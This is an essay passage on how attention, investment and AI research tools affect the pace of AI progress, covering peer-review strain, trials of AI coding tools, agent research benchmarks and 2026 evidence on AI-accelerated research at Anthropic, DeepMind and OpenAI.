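Peer review is already under strain. ICLR (2026) reports that 18,054 people wrote 76,139 reviews for its 2026 conference, about four each. At that workload, 60,000 submissions would need about 55,000 reviewers. About a fifth of the 2026 submissions had no author qualified to review, so they increased the workload without supplying reviewers. For 2027, ICLR capped each person at 20 submissions and allowed each author only one paper with no qualified reviewer among its authors.

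Many reviewers have turned to AI. The detection company Pangram judged that AI had entirely written 21 percent of the ICLR 2026 reviews, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). The Chinese technology site Jiqizhixin (机器之心) collected complaints about the ICLR 2027 reviews in *ICLR 2027首轮评审，槽点有点多* (2026). One researcher said that AI reviewers can list a hundred limitations of any paper but can't tell which ones would undermine it.

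So far it is hard to show that this leads to worse decisions. At ICML 2026 the organisers randomly assigned some reviewers to a rule that banned language models and others to one that allowed limited help. Dudík (2026) reports in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* that the choice of rule had almost no effect on scores or final decisions. However, 22.5 percent of the reviewers under the ban who answered a later survey admitted using a model, so the two groups differed less than the organisers intended. Because both groups reviewed for the same crowded conference, the experiment also can't show how much better reviewers would have done with fewer papers.

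Poor peer review matters less at frontier labs than in universities, because the labs test methods themselves and don't need a conference to approve them. A doctoral student with an unusual idea depends much more on a careful reviewer, and so may a lab that hopes to find such ideas elsewhere.

### Warnings that may have drawn builders in

Some people argue that warnings about AI also sped up its development, by convincing ambitious founders and investors that it would be enormously powerful. In February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, perhaps the best-known author of such warnings, had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most things people can.) Altman said that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start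 OpenAI.

The history of DeepMind partly supports him. In 2010 two of its founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, spoke at a conference organised by Yudkowsky's institute, where they met the investor Peter Thiel. Thiel's fund invested £1.4 million in the company. Elon Musk also invested, and said in 2014 that he wanted to keep an eye on AI, not to make a return.

The evidence on OpenAI is more direct, because a lawsuit made some of its founders' emails public. In February 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. That May he told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, and that it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". They announced OpenAI in December with pledges of $1 billion, but it had received less than $140 million in donations by the time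 it set up a commercial arm in 2019. Musk did something similar in March 2023, when he signed an open letter asking labs to pause the training of their most powerful models for six months and also founded a new AI company, xAI.

There are good reasons to doubt that the warnings made much difference. Legg had finished a doctoral thesis on superintelligent machines in 2008, and Hassabis had planned to build AI for years, so both wanted to build it before they met Thiel. Other investors might have funded them, at least after the ImageNet result. Google had its own deep learning group, and its researchers invented the Transformer without needing warnings to interest them in AI. Altman's tribute is weak evidence because he was writing, perhaps teasingly, about a prominent critic of his company.

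The case for a large effect rests mainly on OpenAI. Google had a capable chatbot in 2021 but did not offer it to the public. Without OpenAI, the rush that followed ChatGPT and some of the spending on chips might have started a year or more later. Another company could have started the rush instead, so even this delay is a guess.

Other critics think warnings work as advertising for the labs. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues said the "fearmongering and AI hype" in the letter calling for a pause distracted people from the harm AI was already doing. A claim that a product could end civilisation does suggest that it is powerful, but public warnings have also led to safety laws and demands for limits on AI, which could slow its development. Nobody has measured whether warnings attract more investment than they discourage.

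## Experiments on AI tools as research labour

Attention speeds up AI mainly by bringing in people and money, and until recently money could not produce research without people. If AI systems can do research themselves, a lab can expand its research labour by buying chips to run more copies of a model, and schooling and visas might then matter less. The most rigorous evidence on AI as research labour covers single programming tasks. Evidence on whole labs is newer and more relevant, but establishing cause and effect at that scale is much harder.

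### Trials with programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

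The programmers' tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. They had expected AI to cut their working time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent. They knew their projects so well that AI had little to add, and they rejected more than half of its suggestions after spending time on them.

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) covers 4,867 programmers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Those who received an AI assistant completed 26 percent more tasks, and less experienced programmers gained the most. However, the number of completed tasks can also rise if people divide their work into smaller pieces.

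METR began a larger trial in August 2025. Programmers from the first trial now took 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits took 4 percent less, though neither result rules out a small slowdown. Becker and colleagues think these figures understate the benefit, because 30 to 50 percent of participants said they held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. As the tools improve, the results of such trials will become more important, but the trials will also be harder to run because fewer people will risk having to work without AI.

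### Tests of AI agents on research tasks

Other tests give the whole job to an AI agent, a model that can write code, run it and act on the results. In *RE-Bench* (2024), Wijk, Lin and colleagues compared agents with 61 human experts on seven machine learning tasks, such as making a program run faster. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. The experts gained more from extra time. They were slightly ahead with eight hours, and scored twice as high with 32 hours in total.

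*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asked agents to reproduce 20 recent machine learning papers from scratch. The best agent scored 21 percent of the available marks. On three of the papers, people who had or were studying for machine learning doctorates scored 41 percent after 48 hours, while OpenAI's o1 scored 27 percent.

Both tests used models that are now far behind the frontier. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that by July 2026 Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

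Another test is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public race to train a small language model as fast as possible. Its long record of human improvements can be compared with an agent's. But *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT* points out that an agent may have seen the relevant ideas in its training data, and that the public record leaves out failed attempts. The model also has only 124 million parameters, so an improvement that speeds up its training may not work at frontier scale.

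Most such tests measure engineering more than the choice of what to investigate. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites one experiment on that choice. In some cases, AI beat human experts at predicting which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, though this is easier than coming up with a good idea.

### From a faster task to faster progress

Speeding up one task usually raises a researcher's total output by a smaller factor, and the pace of AI progress by a smaller factor still. Suppose a project takes five days of coding and five days of planning experiments, waiting for them and judging the results. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the project takes five and a half days instead of ten, so the researcher completes 1.82 times as many projects. Even if the coding took no time at all, the researcher would complete only twice as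 many.

If the lab has no extra compute for experiments, it gains less than the researcher does. With Ho and Whitfill's weight of 0.33 for staff, research effort rises by 22 percent. If better methods supply half of AI progress and larger training runs supply the rest, overall progress speeds up by at most 11 percent.

| Quantity | Relative to before |
|---|---|
| Speed of coding | 10 |
| Researcher's output | 1.82 |
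| Lab's research effort | 1.22 |
| Pace of AI progress, without extra duplication | 1.11 |
| Pace of AI progress, with λ = 0.4 | 1.04 |

The last row treats AI help like extra staff who partly duplicate one another's work. This assumption is reasonable for many agents working in parallel, but too pessimistic for a tool that lets each person work faster. The example may also understate the benefit because researchers can change how they work. If code takes less time to write, they can try more small experiments instead of planning each one carefully.

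Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, does a similar calculation in reverse, estimating how much AI would have to help researchers to double a lab's overall progress. She gives researchers and compute equal weight and estimates that methods would have to improve two to three times as fast, which would take four to nine times as much labour. Because faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, she estimates that about ten times as much labour is currently needed.

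Cotra compares this to researchers who experience ten days for every day that passes outside, and doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same by hiring. The calculation supports her doubt, because with a λ of 0.4, making methods improve 2.5 times as fast would take nearly 100 times as many researchers if the lab's compute stayed the same.

Anthropic's staff informally report about a 12-fold gain from AI, close to Cotra's estimate of 10-fold. But the programmers in METR's first trial could not tell whether AI had made them faster or slower. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic staff, criticised its small sample and question framing, and concluded that it provided little evidence about risk. The agreement between the two estimates is therefore weaker evidence than it appears.

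### Anthropic's acceleration

By the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer was adding eight times as much code per day to the company's projects as in 2024, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic says the increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

The most detailed outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

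Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that progress on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers.

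Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively credits AI with about 80 percent of the current acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR's judgement deserves some weight because its staff saw that evidence, but they also said much of it had several plausible interpretations.

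Research compute is one rival explanation. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a lab has a strong incentive to buy more compute for experiments when its researchers become more productive. He estimates that accounting for this reduces AI's share to less than half. The model he uses gives labour a weight of 0.55 and compute a weight of 0.45. If both grew in proportion, labour would account for 55 percent of the extra software progress, which would reduce METR's figure for AI's share from 80 percent to 44 percent.

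But if Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI was indirectly responsible for that part too. Tadepalli's figure is more useful to a government deciding whether to restrict research compute, and METR's is more useful to someone asking what would have happened without AI help.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2026) raises a more serious challenge in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, but Anthropic's did not do so until late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speedup, because the agents were not yet good enough. Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from reasoning training a year later.

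Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that Anthropic's unreleased models are evidence against the idea that progress jumped once and then returned to its old rate. The models are still consistent with nostalgebraist's explanation, in which one change in training raised the rate of progress and the rate stayed higher. A further acceleration in Anthropic's progress without another major change in training would be much better evidence that AI help was responsible.

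### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. DeepMind attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment.

*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that AI writes over 75 percent of the lab's production code. About 88 percent of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. A lab can therefore have AI write most of its code and still speed up little or not at all.

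In an interview published the following month, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, nevertheless called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in its growing capabilities. The two statements can both be true, because even a steady pace probably takes ever more research effort, and AI may have supplied some of it. The lab also released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks, but more frequent releases don't necessarily mean faster progress. Neither statement includes a comparison that could separate AI's contribution from that of compute and staff.

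In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, of OpenAI's models. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, a model processes part of a text and assigns a probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next. The loss is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities, so a lower loss means better predictions.

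Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed data from 13 models tested on OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and then by 0.156 a year, which is 7.1 times as fast. Measured as probability, the typical yearly improvement rose from about 2 percent to 17 percent.

The break might reflect AI's help with research, but human work could also explain it. gw (2026) notes in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If we spread the gains up to November over those two years as well, loss still fell faster than before, but about 2.7 times as fast instead of seven times. Raschka would like to see the same results plotted against training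 compute, which would help to separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better methods.

The measurements may also be flawed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions that OpenAI tested the models on little text and may not have corrected the results for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. That change came with GPT-4o, though, so it can't easily explain a break in 2026.

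Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that produces reasoning models, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). In 2026, by contrast, loss broke from its trend while the Epoch Capabilities Index did not. METR tentatively explains the gap between loss and capability by differences in how well models use many tokens of output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). A sevenfold change in the fall of loss therefore does not mean a sevenfold change in AI progress.

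Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures that could make such records more informative. The measures include how researchers divide their time, how many researchers a lab employs, how it divides its compute, and what share of research spending goes to capital rather than pay. Chan and colleagues also suggest randomised comparisons of people and AI on research work. Labs could report the sensitive figures to governments in confidence, and the public might see only industry totals.

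These measures work best together. If a lab's progress accelerated while its headcount, experiment compute and training runs grew at their usual rates, AI help would be the most likely cause. A rising capital share alone would be weak evidence of AI help, because buying chips for larger training runs also raises it.

### What happens to the people

Skilled staff may become less important. Chan and colleagues note that a lab can run many automated researchers in parallel, day and night, as long as it has the compute. The lab might then cut its human staff. Sam Altman expects OpenAI to have an automated AI researcher by 2028, before most students who began a degree in 2026 will finish it. If he is right, education policies that start now will add few researchers by then.

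The few people who direct AI systems could instead become more valuable. In the ten-day project, the half that AI can't do takes up 91 percent of the researcher's time once coding is fast. Doing that half 10 percent faster now lets a researcher complete 9 percent more projects, up from 4.8 percent before. Because everyone's output has also risen, the same improvement yields more than three times as many extra projects as before. This would help explain very high pay for leading researchers, and would make a visa for one of them more valuable even if a visa for an ordinary programmer became less valuable.

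The evidence from 2026 fits the second possibility better, since people still guide most code changes at Google DeepMind. But their advantage lasts only while AI can't do the remaining work. AI could also make experts scarcer in the meantime. Chan and colleagues cite reports that AI tools can already do some of the work expected of junior researchers, and labs that stop hiring juniors would lose one of the main ways people learn to direct research.
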